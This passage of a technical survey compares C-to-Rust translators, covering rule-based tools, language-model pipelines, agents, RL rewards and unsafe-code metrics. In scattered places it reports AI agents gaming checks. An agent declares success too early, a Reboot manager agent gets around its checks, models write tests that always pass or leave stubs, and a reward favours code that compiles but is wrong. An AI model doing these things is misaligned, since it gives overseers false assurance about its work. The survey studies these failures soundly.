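The compiler accepts this function. But suppose the C program calls it with `transfer(&balance[i], &balance[j], 50)`, where a user has typed the account numbers `i` and `j`. The compiler rejects the Rust counterpart, `transfer(&mut balance[i], &mut balance[j], 50)`, because the call borrows `balance` mutably twice at the same time. If `i` equals `j`, both mutable references would point to the same number, which Rust forbids. The function writes through both pointers, so neither can become a read-only reference, and no choice of ordinary references works for both the function and the call.

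Two pointers to the same memory are aliases. In this example, the compiler rejects the call even if an earlier line ensures that `i` and `j` differ, because it doesn't use that fact. Emre (2023), in *Aliasing Limits on Translating C to Safe Rust*, reports that this imprecision severely limits existing tools, since the compiler treats many safe uses of pointers as potentially unsafe. One remedy is to run a more precise analysis and express its results in a form the ordinary compiler can use. This raised the share of converted pointers from 12% to 21%, a large improvement that still leaves almost four in five unconverted.

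A translator can also avoid the problem by accepting only a subset of C. Fromherz and Protzenko's *Scylla* (2024) translates such a subset into safe Rust, with no unsafe version in between. It has rules for replacing pointer arithmetic and for deciding whether a pointer should own its memory or borrow it. The code's owner must first rewrite any C outside the subset, which is impractical for some programs because of how they share memory.

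### What people do instead

A programmer translating `transfer` by hand would probably drop the two pointers. The Rust function could instead take the whole list of balances and two account numbers, then run `balances[from] -= amount` and `balances[to] += amount`. Each statement borrows the list once, so the compiler accepts the code even when the account numbers are equal. But every caller then has to pass different arguments, and a rule that works on one function at a time can't make that change.

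To study how people approach the task, Li and colleagues gave computer security students, most of them new to Rust, 20 days to translate one of eight C programs of 322 to 536 lines without unsafe code. They analysed the work of the 33 students who consented. The students could use any tool, including C2Rust and language models. All of them re-expressed the program's logic in Rust instead of closely following the C's structure and data flow. Different students also found different safe designs for the same program, so a tool would have no single correct rewrite to find.

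Most of the students produced reasonable safe translations, which rarely ran more than 20% slower than the C. But nearly all the translations behaved differently from the C on some input, sometimes because of undefined behaviour and sometimes because of logic errors. C2Rust, by contrast, keeps the behaviour but gains no safety. Translations of the same program also tended to fail the same tests. Agreement between two people's translations would therefore be weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because both may have misread the C in the same way.

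### Choosing types for a whole program

Safe Rust does offer a type, `Rc<RefCell<T>>`, for values that several parts of a program need to change. It lets a value have several owners and checks the borrowing rules while the program runs, and the program panics if it breaks them. Using this type for every pointer would make it possible to express any C interface in safe Rust, but each access would be slower.

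Chen, Coughlin and Bond (2026), in *&INATOR*, try to use it only where a program needs it. Their tool chooses Rust types for struct fields, function arguments and return values, and leaves the function bodies to a person or another translator. They call a choice correct if some safe Rust program with those types could behave the same way as the C program, and precise if no other correct choice has less overhead. For a function that overwrites a number through a pointer, `&mut i32` is both correct and precise. `&i32` would be incorrect because the function couldn't write through it, and `Rc<RefCell<i32>>` would be correct but add unnecessary overhead.

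The right type often depends on distant code. In one example, `main` keeps a pointer into the middle of a linked list while another function changes the list. This forces the list's links to use `RefCell`, although nothing in that second function shows why. The tool therefore analyses the whole program and turns the rules on types, borrowing and behaviour into constraints for a solver. On several benchmark programs it found correct and precise types almost everywhere, but it took hours for a few thousand lines. It doesn't yet support threads, unions or pointers to functions.

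A function with the correct types can still have mistakes in its body. Suppose `transfer` received two `RefCell` values. A body that borrows, changes and releases each balance in turn works for any pair of accounts. If it instead borrows both balances before changing either, it still compiles, but it panics when someone transfers money from an account to itself. Both versions would pass tests that always use two different accounts.

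### Locks, unions and files

Other tools deal with one C feature at a time, usually one where C programmers follow a convention that Rust can enforce. Peng and colleagues list several by Hong and Ryu, which process C2Rust's output. Concrat, for example, converts C locks to Rust locks. A C lock is separate from the data it protects, and programmers have to remember to take it. In Rust, the lock contains the data, so code can't normally reach the data without locking first. To make the conversion, Concrat has to infer which lock protects which data.

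Hong and Ryu's *To Tag, or Not to Tag* (2024) covers the translation of unions, which store values of different types in the same memory. C programs often keep a separate number, called a tag, to record which type is stored, but the compiler doesn't check the tag. Rust's `enum` combines the tag with the value and requires code to check the tag before using the value. Their 2025 tool Forcrat replaces C's functions for reading and writing files with Rust's. Another of their tools rewrites functions that return results through pointers so that they return the results directly.

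### The speed of translated code

C2Rust's output can also be slower than the C, even when it behaves identically. Yuan and colleagues measured this with version 0.22.1 on 20 projects of 1,000 to 180,000 lines. They studied eight of the projects closely and used the other twelve to test a remedy. In the eight studied closely, the Rust was more than 3% slower on 12 of 19 operations, and more than 25% slower on eight of those. Results varied widely within a single project. Of three hashing functions in the xxHash library, one kept its speed and another became 62% slower.

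They traced the slowdowns to nine causes. Two are checks that the C doesn't make, on array positions and on conversions from floating-point numbers to integers. In bzip2, for example, the Rust checks that a position is below 256 although the surrounding loops already guarantee it. Two others are optimisations that the compiler applies only to the C: processing several array elements at once, and merging a small function into its caller.

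The remaining five are patterns in the source code, such as allocating the same temporary memory repeatedly, copying data byte by byte, or choosing the same branch on every pass through a loop. Aliasing also matters, because with raw pointers the compiler often can't determine whether a write to one address changes the value at another, so the compiled code reads memory again. One function in the arithmetic library libzahl contained 73 read instructions in Rust and 24 in C.

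PerfR, their tool for recovering the speed, finds the slowest functions and looks for these nine patterns. A language model then rewrites the matching code, and PerfR keeps a rewrite only if the program runs faster and still gives the same outputs on a set of generated inputs. On the other twelve projects, PerfR improved 40 of 41 operations. Yuan and colleagues also gave the C2Rust output to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with the same model and a 30-minute limit per project.

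| Operation | C2Rust | After Codex | After PerfR |
|---|---|---|---|
| http-parser, reading responses | +294.8% | +235.3% | +12.3% |
| fzy, searching a list | +51.0% | +44.9% | +36.1% |
| miniz, checksums | +16.7% | +16.7% | −66.0% |
| zopfli, compression | −25.9% | −25.9% | −31.4% |

The figures give running time relative to the C, so a negative number means the Rust was faster. After PerfR's changes, 18 of the 41 operations ran faster than the C. Some of the speedup went beyond recovering what the translation had lost. The checksum code improved because the model replaced byte-by-byte processing with block processing, and a programmer could probably have made a similar change in the C.

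### What a fixed rule can earn

C2Rust turns `int *` into a raw pointer in every program. A reviewer can examine that rule once, and the conclusion holds wherever C2Rust applies the rule. The same input gives the same output, so anyone can reproduce a fault, and once the tool is fixed, every owner can rerun the translation. When C2Rust can't translate a function, it leaves the function out and prints a warning with the reason, so an owner who reads the warnings knows what is missing. If other code calls the missing function, the program usually won't build.

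This trust covers only behaviour, and it ends when another tool edits the output. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Crown could in theory produce code that doesn't compile, though they never saw it happen. A language model's code may compile but give different answers, which is worse. Codex changed the output of four of the 41 operations while trying to make them faster. PerfR changed none on the inputs that Yuan and colleagues tried, but the evidence for that is now a set of tests instead of the rule.

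The rules may also contain mistakes, and so may the code that applies them. Immunant's *Releases*, the tool's list of changes, includes a fix in version 0.18.0 for operators that change a value while computing a result. Such a bug can affect every program that uses the construct. Likewise, the code that C2Rust uses to read command-line arguments made the greeting program panic on José, and it will make other translated programs panic on such input. Reviewing the rule for pointers would not reveal this bug, but one correction to C2Rust would fix it in all these programs.

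## Translating with language models and agents

A language model can redesign `transfer` together with all its callers, which a fixed rule can't, but it may also translate the same construct differently each time. Confidence in the result therefore has to come from the software around the model, which determines what the model may decide and which of its answers to reject. Some translators give the model one function at a time and reject any answer containing unsafe code, while others give an agent a folder of C files and a page of instructions.

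### One query for the whole program

The simplest method is to paste the whole C program into a prompt, ask for Rust and save the answer. The model can't compile or run anything, and no other software compiles or runs the code before the user receives it, so this method guarantees nothing about the translation.

Schesch and Ernst tested three models as a baseline for ACTOR. On the 210 TRACTOR cases other than the SPHINCS+ variants, most of them short programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 156, GPT-5.4 passed 154 and Kimi K2.5 passed 118. None of the models translated any SPHINCS+ variant correctly. On CRUST-Bench, a set of 100 C projects with hand-written Rust interfaces and tests, Gemini often left out the markers that separate one file from the next, so most of its answers could not be split into files. One round of compiling and correcting might have fixed this.

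### One piece at a time: IDEAS

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes a translator from Intel that uses a language model to write the Rust and ordinary software for everything else. The translator, IDEAS, divides the C program into functions, data structures and global variables, and translates them in dependency order, so that whatever a function uses already exists in Rust. The model translates pieces that depend on each other in a circle together.

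Fixed rules determine what goes into the model's prompt for each piece. The prompt contains about 3,500 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of standing instructions, the C code to translate, some C code that uses it, and the relevant Rust so far. IDEAS includes the full Rust code of functions one call away and only the signatures of the rest. This saves space and loses little, because a Rust signature contains everything the compiler needs to check that a call is memory-safe. The model can't open other files, run programs or choose where its answer goes.

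The model's translation must then pass several checks. Every translated module starts with `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which makes the compiler reject any unsafe block. If the code doesn't compile, IDEAS prompts the model again, up to a set number of attempts.

Testing the piece inside the old program requires a wrapper with a C interface, so that the remaining C code can call it. The standard tool bindgen generates the wrapper's signature from the C code, and the model fills in only the body. IDEAS rejects the wrapper if even one byte of the signature has changed. Wrappers may contain unsafe code, but they stay outside the safe part of the translation, and the owner can discard them once no C code is left to call them.

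IDEAS translates a C project one piece at a time. After each piece, it builds the mixed C and Rust program and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the model translates that piece again from scratch. A failure points to the newest piece, and the project's owner can use the tests to measure a half-finished translation.

Together these steps guarantee that the core contains no unsafe code and that the C interface is intact. Without tests, they provide much less assurance about the code's behaviour. Arvinte and Cornelius withheld the tests when they translated libgit2, a large library for the version-control system Git, and the result compiled but crashed on some commands. On 80 small TRACTOR projects, feeding test results back to the model raised the number of fully correct translations from 63 to 70 with GPT-5.4, and from 73 to 75 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

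### An untyped pointer in IDEAS

One structure from a C library for growable arrays and hash tables shows why the choice of context matters:

```c
typedef struct {
    size_t length;       // number of items
    size_t capacity;     // room for this many
    void *hash_table;    // an address, but of what?
    ptrdiff_t temp;
} stbds_array_header;
```

The type `void *` means an address with no record of what is stored there. C programmers keep track of that themselves, but safe Rust needs an actual type. The structure's definition doesn't specify one, so a model that saw only the definition would have to guess from the field's name.

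IDEAS therefore searches the C code for functions that use the structure. There may be hundreds, too many for one prompt, so it ranks them by the difficult constructs they involve. Untyped pointers come first, followed by pointers to functions, unions, ordinary pointers, arrays and plain fields. It compares the counts in that order, so one untyped pointer outweighs any number of plain fields. Among the code it selects is a function that looks up a key, with this line:

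```c
stbds_hash_index *table = (stbds_hash_index *)header->hash_table;
```

The line treats the untyped address as a pointer to a `stbds_hash_index`, another structure in the library. IDEAS had already translated that structure, so its Rust version was in the prompt too. With this context, GPT-5.6 Sol translated the field in the same way in ten attempts out of ten:

```rust
pub hash_table: Option<Box<stbds_hash_index>>,
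```

The field now either is empty or owns exactly one hash index, and the compiler will reject code that treats it as anything else.

A mistake here would take a lot of work to fix because almost everything else in the library builds on its data structures. If the model had chosen a plain block of bytes, for instance, the structure would have compiled, and the problem would have appeared only many functions later. IDEAS therefore tests data structures before translating the functions that use them. The model writes code that converts the C structure to Rust and back, and a test that checks whether the result matches the original. A properly written test will fail if the Rust version has lost a field. But the model writes the conversions and the test in the same answer, and Arvinte and Cornelius warn that it could write conversions that do nothing or tests that always pass.

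### Literal first, idiomatic second: SACTOR

IDEAS prompts the model to write safe Rust from the start. *SACTOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model first get the behaviour right, then make the code safe and idiomatic.

In the first stage, C2Rust translates the data types and the model translates the functions, with unsafe code allowed. Each translated function keeps its C signature, so SACTOR can link it into the C program in place of the original and run the project's tests. SACTOR moves on only when all the tests pass.

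In the second stage, the model rewrites each function without unsafe code. Crown's ownership analysis supplies hints, such as which pointers own their memory and which point to arrays. C code can't call the new functions through their Rust signatures, so the model also writes a short specification of how the C values correspond to the Rust ones. For example, a pointer might become a slice whose length is in a neighbouring field. A rule-based generator turns the specification into an adapter, the model fills in any conversions that the rules don't cover, and the tests run again.

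The second stage is much harder. With GPT-4o, an old model, SACTOR completed the literal stage for 32 of 50 CRUST-Bench programs but the idiomatic stage for only 8 of those 32. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both completed the literal stage for the 77 functions of the audio and video library libogg, but their success rates at the idiomatic stage were 53% and 78%. Some failures occur because a faulty adapter makes a correct function fail its tests. SACTOR also stops with an error if the program has circular dependencies, which IDEAS can handle.

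Zhou and colleagues call their standard "soft equivalence", and they acknowledge that it depends on how much of the program the tests exercise. If no test reaches a function, the mixed program will pass the tests no matter what that function does.

The software that splits up the program can itself cause problems. SmartC2Rust also divides a program into segments, translates each one, and repairs it using compiler and test feedback. About 2% of its output was unsafe code, the lowest share of any system that Schesch and Ernst measured. But it needs a complete, runnable program, so anyone translating a library must first write a small C program that calls each function. Wang and colleagues, who built Reboot, spent more than five days trying to run SmartC2Rust on their interpreters. They got about a third of one interpreter's functions to compile but never got a working program. They were unsure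 whether the method or the implementation was at fault.

### A skeleton to fill in: EvoC2Rust

Bottom-up translation produces a whole Rust program only at the end. *EvoC2Rust* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a skeleton of the whole program. The tool extracts the C project's files, types, macros and function signatures and converts them into Rust. Each function body is `unimplemented!()`, which type-checks but panics if the program runs it. The skeleton compiles, so the model can replace the bodies one at a time and check that each still fits with the rest.

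EvoC2Rust also gives the model a library of Rust substitutes for C features. A C pointer becomes a `Ptr<i32>`, which supports pointer arithmetic, and a C loop becomes a `c_for!` macro that behaves like the original. For each piece of C, the tool adds the most similar examples from this library to the prompt. This makes translation easier, but the Rust still looks like C, and its safety depends partly on whether the substitutes are sound.

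When code fails to compile, EvoC2Rust uses one query to repair mismatched brackets and fixed rules to correct common mistakes, then uses the model to repair the remaining errors. It generates several candidate repairs and keeps only those that reduce the number of compiler errors. However, a repair can meet this criterion and still change what the program does.

The skeleton's guarantee covers only how the parts fit together, so a program full of untouched stubs would compile. On large projects, even compilation is difficult. In *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust*, Le-Anh, Le and colleagues (2026) ran EvoC2Rust on eight C projects of 11,000 to 84,000 lines, with two models, and none of the results compiled as a whole. They attribute this to dependencies between modules, which the skeleton was meant to handle.

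### Rewriting C2Rust's output

Another approach starts with working but unsafe Rust from C2Rust and asks a model to improve it. C2SaferRust does this in units of up to 150 lines, using tests to guide its revisions. Much of the C style remains. Wang and colleagues report that for the Unix command `tail`, 1,758 lines of C became 11,663 lines of Rust with 297 raw pointer declarations, while Reboot produced 2,511 lines with none. The model also lacks information that C2Rust discarded, including comments and macros. On the TRACTOR benchmark, C2SaferRust passed fewer tests than the C2Rust output it started from, partly because it changed signatures that C callers needed.

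Newer systems make smaller changes and reject any that break the program. *ENCRUST* (2026) replaces one unsafe function at a time with a safe version and a wrapper. If the replacement repeatedly fails to compile or pass all the tests, ENCRUST restores the old function, so the program still passes its tests after each step. Some problems span several functions, such as global variables that many functions change. An agent with 17 tools works on these by searching and editing the whole program, and its changes must also compile and pass the tests.

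*From C to Idiomatic Rust* (Sartakov, 2026) gives an agent a similar task on iodine, a 12,500-line program that carries internet traffic inside domain-name queries. The agent rewrites one function, compiles it and runs the tests. If the new version behaves differently from the old one, the system traces both and shows the agent where they diverge. A person chooses what to rewrite next and sets the overall design.

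In one iodine function, the agent replaces a C pointer pattern that C2Rust copies exactly. The function reads a name from a network packet. It receives a pointer to a pointer and moves the inner pointer forward as it reads. In the idiomatic version, it receives the whole packet as a slice and a number for the current position, and Rust checks every access. To make that change, the agent has to recognise that the pointer to a pointer serves as a reading position, which can't be determined from its type alone.

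### Observing the C program as it runs

The translators described so far all infer a pointer's purpose from the C code. Syzygy also runs the C program and gives the model a record of the run along with the code. For `hash_table`, this record could show what the pointer held. Syzygy translates the tests along with the code so it can run the Rust as it goes.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a recording covers only the paths that the program took. If a pointer was never null during the recorded runs, the model may wrongly treat it as one that can never be null. Outsiders have little to test this on because Syzygy's developers have released only one translated program, the compressor Zopfli, and not the tool itself.

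### A free agent with two prompts: ACTOR

ACTOR gives an off-the-shelf agent the C project and a prompt of 116 to 536 words, depending on the kind of project. It has no parser and no fixed order of work. The agent can read every file, choose its own strategy, pass parts of the job to other agents, and redesign data structures across the whole program.

An agent then receives a second prompt to test the translation against the original C code. For a library, the agent typically writes a program that loads both versions, calls the same functions with the same inputs, and compares the results. It starts with small utility functions and works up to the functions that call them. The agent picks the inputs, writes the tests, and fixes whatever it finds, so the surrounding software guarantees little more than that this second step happens. Schesch and Ernst prevented the agent from accessing the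 benchmark's own tests.

To find out which instructions mattered, the researchers removed parts of the translation prompt and ran ACTOR again with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The table shows how many cases passed. The CRUST-Bench figures leave out 13 projects with faulty tests.

| Translation prompt | TRACTOR (of 338) | CRUST-Bench, no tests supplied (of 87) | CRUST-Bench, tests supplied (of 87) |
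|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 319 | 56 | 75 |
| Without "divide into subtasks" | 313 | 56 | 79 |
| Without "compile, fix, iterate" | 249 | 31 | 73 |
| Without guidance on build options | 204 | 55 | 76 |
| Minimal | 171 | 41 | 75 |

Without the instruction to compile, fix errors and iterate, the agent solved 70 fewer TRACTOR cases. Schesch and Ernst report that it "declares victory too early" on hard cases. On CRUST-Bench, the instruction mattered just as much when the agent had no tests, but hardly at all when it had them. A failing test presumably keeps the agent working even without the instruction.

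Removing the guidance on build options had an even larger effect, lowering the total from 319 to 204, but the entire drop came from one program, SPHINCS+. Without the guidance, the agent built only one SPHINCS+ variant correctly, compared with 116 under the complete prompt. Similarly, the validation step raised the total from 230 to 325 in the agent framework Kiro, but 92 of the 95 additional passes were SPHINCS+ variants. On the other 210 cases, passes rose only from 194 to 197.

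Telling the agent to divide the work made no clear difference, apparently because it does so without being told. The prompts may work better on these benchmarks than on other programs, since Schesch and Ernst refined them on the benchmark programs.

ACTOR is cheap to run. Translating all of TRACTOR cost $93 with Kiro and about $570 with Claude Code, which charges differently. SPHINCS+, the largest program at 6,611 lines, took 76 minutes and cost $3.61 with Kiro. Validation accounted for about 58% of the time and money.

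### Agents under supervision: Reboot

Reboot's agents may also restructure the program freely, but the system limits how much they attempt at once and has other agents check the work. A single feature of an interpreter, such as regular expressions, can involve code in many files, so Wang and colleagues divide the translation by feature instead of by function.

Agents first remove features from the C program one or a few at a time. The JavaScript interpreter mujs goes through 16 such reductions, until it can do little more than print a piece of text. Every reduced version still runs and has its own tests. The agents translate the smallest version into Rust and then restore the features in reverse order. At each step, they have a C program with exactly the features that the Rust version should have.

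Within a step, a translator agent writes the code. A validator runs the tests and looks for cheating, such as hard-coded answers. A reviewer rejects unsafe code and rechecks the validator's conclusions. A manager reads their reports and decides who works next, but it can't edit the code. An ordinary program above the manager blocks steps taken in the wrong order, such as finishing before the review. This program can guarantee that a review happens, but not that the review is good, because the reviewer uses the same model as the translator, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

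| Interpreter | Lines of C | Hours | Cost | Human interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 6,332 | 36.0 | $714 | 1 |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 27.7 | $463 | 1 |
| wren | 8,325 | 46.2 | $950 | 8 |
| picoc | 8,486 | 46.2 | $971 | 4 |
| mujs | 17,090 | 44.8 | $958 | 4 |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 90.5 | $1,782 | 11 |

This is about $70 per thousand lines of Rust, compared with about $11 for ACTOR in Claude Code on programs that were mostly far smaller. The agents asked for help 125 times. Another agent answered 96 of those requests, and one of Reboot's designers handled the other 29. Each of these interventions took about five minutes, though someone new to the system might need more time. In 17 of them, the designer clarified the task or the procedure, for example by explaining that passing some of the tests was not enough. Six corrected an agent that had strayed from its task, such as a translator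 that spent three rounds writing analysis instead of code. Only three were design decisions, and the rest dealt with technical faults.

Dividing the work by feature seems to be worth the effort. Wang and colleagues also had the same agents translate each program all at once. The agents finished five interpreters this way, but the translations' pass rates on hidden tests were 6 to 20 percentage points lower. On pocketpy, the largest, the agents failed twice, and in the second attempt the manager itself began to get around the checks.

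### Training models for translation

The systems above use general-purpose models as they are. Some researchers instead train a small model for translation by reinforcement learning. The model produces many translations, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on exactly what the score, or reward, measures.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters for a system called DepTrans. The reward for a translation is

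R = 1 / (1 + N) + A,

where N is the number of compiler errors. For a single function with tests, A is the share of tests that the translation passes. Code from larger projects often can't run by itself, so there A measures how closely the translation resembles an existing Rust version. A correct program with an unusual design can therefore score lower than a wrong one that looks familiar.

*Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TRAVEL, a system trained with a stricter reward. A larger model generates five test inputs for each C function, and running the C program on them gives the correct outputs. The Rust translation scores −1 if it doesn't compile or gets every output wrong. Otherwise, its score is the fraction of outputs it gets right.

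Both systems compare each translation with others of the same function. They subtract the group's average reward from the translation's reward and divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training favours translations with a positive result. Suppose a model produces four translations of one function. The second and fourth columns below give the rewards, and the columns beside them give the results.

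| Translation | DepTrans reward | Compared with group | TRAVEL reward | Compared with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles, half the outputs right | 1.5 | +1.41 | 0.5 | +1.73 |
| Compiles, every output wrong | 1.0 | +0.47 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Three compiler errors | 0.25 | −0.94 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Three compiler errors | 0.25 | −0.94 | −1 | −0.58 |

In this example, DepTrans's reward makes the model more likely to write a program that compiles but is always wrong. That can help early in training, when few translations compile, but it isn't what an owner wants. TRAVEL's reward gives no credit for compiling alone.

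TRAVEL adds a second reward for the model's written reasoning, which another trained model scores. The scoring model learned to predict which reasoning led to translations that passed the five tests, so its score is largely a prediction of the test result and adds little independent evidence of correctness. Neither reward has a term for unsafe code, although TRAVEL's prompts and examples encourage safe types.

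In DepTrans, training let a small model slightly outperform one without that training that had over four times as many parameters. The small model's translations compiled in 60.7% of cases but behaved correctly in only 43.5%.

A system can also learn without changing the model. In *Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), agents write down lessons from past failures, such as how to handle the zero byte that ends a C string. A second agent then writes small C programs designed to make translations that follow each lesson fail. If one does fail, a third agent revises the lesson, and the system accepts the revision only if the same program is then translated successfully. People can read and correct these lessons, unlike a model's parameters.

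### Fixed pipelines or free agents

Arvinte and Cornelius argue for tightly controlling the model, because an unconstrained agent may gather unneeded context, make wasteful tool calls and repeatedly rewrite earlier code. If finished code isn't rewritten, a Rust developer can review it while the translation continues. Their pipeline also enforces a ban on unsafe code, while ACTOR only prompts for safe Rust "where possible".

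Schesch and Ernst reply that such pipelines need a lot of specialised software, which breaks on unfamiliar programs and has to be rebuilt for other languages. SmartC2Rust, for example, needs 38,000 lines of Python. An agent that sees the whole program can also make changes that a piecewise translator can't, such as replacing a linked list with a Rust vector throughout. They found that translating from scratch worked better than repairing C2Rust's output, even when that output behaved correctly.

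Test scores don't show whether IDEAS or ACTOR is better. On what appears to be largely the same set of small TRACTOR projects, IDEAS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no test feedback translated 73 of 80 correctly, and ACTOR in Claude Code translated 79 of 86 correctly.

There is some evidence that a structured workflow helps agents translate larger programs. Le-Anh and colleagues built RustPrint, in which agents first document the C project, then plan the translation and check it against that documentation. On their eight projects, RustPrint and plain Claude Code both produced Rust that compiled, but RustPrint's code passed 95% of the translated tests and Claude Code's passed 80%. RustPrint also preserved more features, 93% against 53%, but that score compares documentation of the two programs, which RustPrint is designed to match. The test results are more convincing, though the two systems also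 translated the tests. Reboot's failures on pocketpy also suggest that structure helps.

The two sides also borrow from each other. When a project has no tests, IDEAS gives an agent a command line and lets it decide how to write them. ACTOR's agents work within two fixed steps, and its most valuable instructions supply facts that the C source doesn't contain, such as which variants to build. The choice between the two sides matters less to an owner than whether software enforces a requirement or a prompt only states it. Software can enforce many requirements without restricting how an agent works. For example, the owner can run the compiler and the tests outside the agent's control and prevent it from editing the tests or the C.

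Better models may strengthen the case for free agents, but they don't remove the need for such checks. The evaluations of IDEAS, SACTOR, ACTOR and Reboot all used models released before September 2026, so current models may well do better. In practice, people remain involved. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted rewrite of the C image library giflib, and InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) notes that the translation needed continued human oversight. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes a more recent translation, from Python instead of C. The company's Claude model took about a week to write a first version of the core of the service that customers use to reach Claude. Finding a way to verify that the new service behaved like the old one was harder.

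## What compilation and counts of unsafe code show

Compiling a translation takes minutes and needs no tests. But it is easy to read too much into the result, because a large program that compiles without unsafe code looks finished.

### What follows when safe Rust compiles

A translation that compiles with `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the start of every module, as in IDEAS, is memory-safe if its libraries are sound. Arvinte and Cornelius point out that it also has no data races, in which one thread changes memory while another is using it.

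The condition about libraries matters because the `forbid` line applies only to the code it heads, so a translator can move an unsafe operation into an imported library and the program will still compile.

Successful compilation doesn't show that a translated program produces the right output. The Rust compiler processes only the Rust code, so it can't compare the translation with the original C. A translation that compiles may return wrong results, panic on its first input, or consist largely of empty functions.

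*SafeTrans* illustrates the gap between compiling and passing tests. GPT-4o translated 2,653 small C programs, and 558 of the translations failed to compile. Given the compiler's error messages, the model got 522 of those 558 (93.5%) to compile, but only 43.4% of the repaired programs passed their tests. For the weaker Llama 3, the figures were 58.1% and 14.1%. Current models would surely do better.

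### The libgit2 translation

In a much larger example, Arvinte and Cornelius used IDEAS to translate the command-line example program of libgit2 from about 112,000 lines of C into about 116,000 lines of Rust. They withheld the existing tests to find out whether a developer would need little effort to repair a translation that was memory-safe but untested.

The C code contained about 4,600 functions, data structures and global variables. IDEAS translated these with Claude Opus 4.6, including one group of 133 that all depended on each other. Each piece cost about 55 cents on average, or roughly $2,500 in total. The model never failed more than four times in a row before its code compiled. The finished program had no unsafe blocks.

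The command `git help` worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. The crash was a panic, so it did not corrupt memory.

One cause was a comparison of two addresses where the program needed to compare contents. Rust allows both in safe code:

```rust
std::ptr::eq(a, b)   // are a and b the same object in memory?
*a == *b             // do they have equal contents?
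```

In the translation, the address comparison was always false. C programs often share one record through several pointers, so comparing addresses works. Safe Rust programs more often copy the record, and a copy has a different address. The compiler didn't reject the comparison because comparing addresses can't damage memory.

IDEAS also left several file-system functions as stubs, which have the right signature but do none of the work. The code that stores Git's objects lacked several operations, including one for writing data as a stream. The model received only compiler errors as feedback, and a stub can compile without errors.

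A developer then repaired the program with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a code editor. The repair took four sessions, about eight hours of the developer's time, and $6.50 in model fees. Correcting the comparison took one line. Afterwards, the program ran libgit2's benchmark script without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own repository.

This is a good result for so little work, but it doesn't cover the whole program. The output was shown to be correct for only one command on one repository, and completing a benchmark script shows only that its commands no longer crash. The developer also had to read the model's reasoning carefully, and the low model fee doesn't include that work.

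### Five ways to count unsafe code

Most translations contain some unsafe code, so researchers count it. The result depends heavily on the unit. The function below is a version of the earlier `transfer`, with the amount as a 64-bit number:

```rust
fn transfer(from: *mut i32, to: *mut i32, amount: i64) {
    if amount <= 0 { return; }
    let change = amount as i32;
    unsafe { *from -= change; }
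    unsafe { *to += change; }
}
```

The next version does exactly the same thing, but with a single unsafe block around the whole body:

```rust
fn transfer(from: *mut i32, to: *mut i32, amount: i64) {
    unsafe {
        if amount <= 0 { return; }
        let change = amount as i32;
        *from -= change;
        *to += change;
    }
}
```

| Measure | Two small blocks | One large block |
|---|---|---|
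| Unsafe blocks | 2 | 1 |
| Lines inside unsafe blocks | 2 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Raw-pointer declarations | 2 | 2 |
| Raw-pointer dereferences | 2 | 2 |
| Type casts inside unsafe blocks | 0 | 1 |

Wrapping the body halves the number of unsafe blocks and doubles the number of unsafe lines. The pointer counts don't change. Both versions contain two dereferences, where the code follows a pointer to the memory it refers to.

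The line count measures how much code a reviewer has to watch, but not how many dangerous operations the program contains. The large block needs more watching because a programmer could later add another dereference inside it without writing `unsafe` again.

*Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (Dehghan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports several of these measures together for its translator, Rustine. Rustine first rewrites pointer arithmetic in the C code as array indexing, which has a direct counterpart in safe Rust. For example, reading through `*w++` becomes reading `w[w_idx]` and then adding 1 to `w_idx`. DeepSeek-V3, an inexpensive model, then translates each piece, and a reasoning model takes over if the code still doesn't compile after eight attempts. All 23 test projects compiled, at an average cost of $0.48.

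Across these projects, the C code contained 4,080 raw pointer declarations and 2,045 dereferences, while the Rust code contained 198 declarations and 126 dereferences. When Dehghan and colleagues skipped the step of rewriting pointer arithmetic before translation and retranslated the affected code, unsafe lines increased by 64% on average.

Two of the projects, an arithmetic library and an image library, show how far the measures can diverge:

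| Project and translator | Pointer declarations | Dereferences | Unsafe lines | Casts | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| libzahl, C2Rust | 193 | 650 | 2,903 | 1,107 | 1,240 |
| libzahl, Rustine | 6 | 1 | 1,731 | 8 | 658 |
| lodepng, C2Rust | 552 | 2,781 | 13,030 | 8,632 | 3,452 |
| lodepng, Rustine | 27 | 17 | 117 | 11 | 39 |

Rustine's translation of libzahl has almost no dereferences left, but only 40% fewer unsafe lines than C2Rust's. A paper that reported only pointer counts would make this translation look almost entirely safe. On lodepng, Rustine does far better than C2Rust on every measure of unsafe code, but its translation fails 157,835 of 683,994 test assertions, even after a developer had up to ten hours to repair it, while C2Rust's passes them all.

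Counts with the same name may not be comparable across papers. Dehghan and colleagues found that some earlier projects counted unsafe code by searching the text for patterns, which is unreliable. Another project's tool missed unsafe code inside methods and some complicated statements, so it undercounted. Dehghan and colleagues recalculated the older translators' figures with their own tool, which reads the compiler's representation of the program.

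For TRACTOR, Okhravi and colleagues modified the Rust compiler to report each operation that requires an unsafe context, such as a raw-pointer dereference or a call to an unsafe function. Both versions of `transfer` score 2, so a translator can't improve its score by moving braces. But the count doesn't show whether an operation was necessary. One team in the program delivered a safe function and an unsafe wrapper for C callers, but the wrapper contained a complete second implementation and never called the safe function. Okhravi and colleagues therefore also describe the unsafe code in words.

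### The contract sets the count

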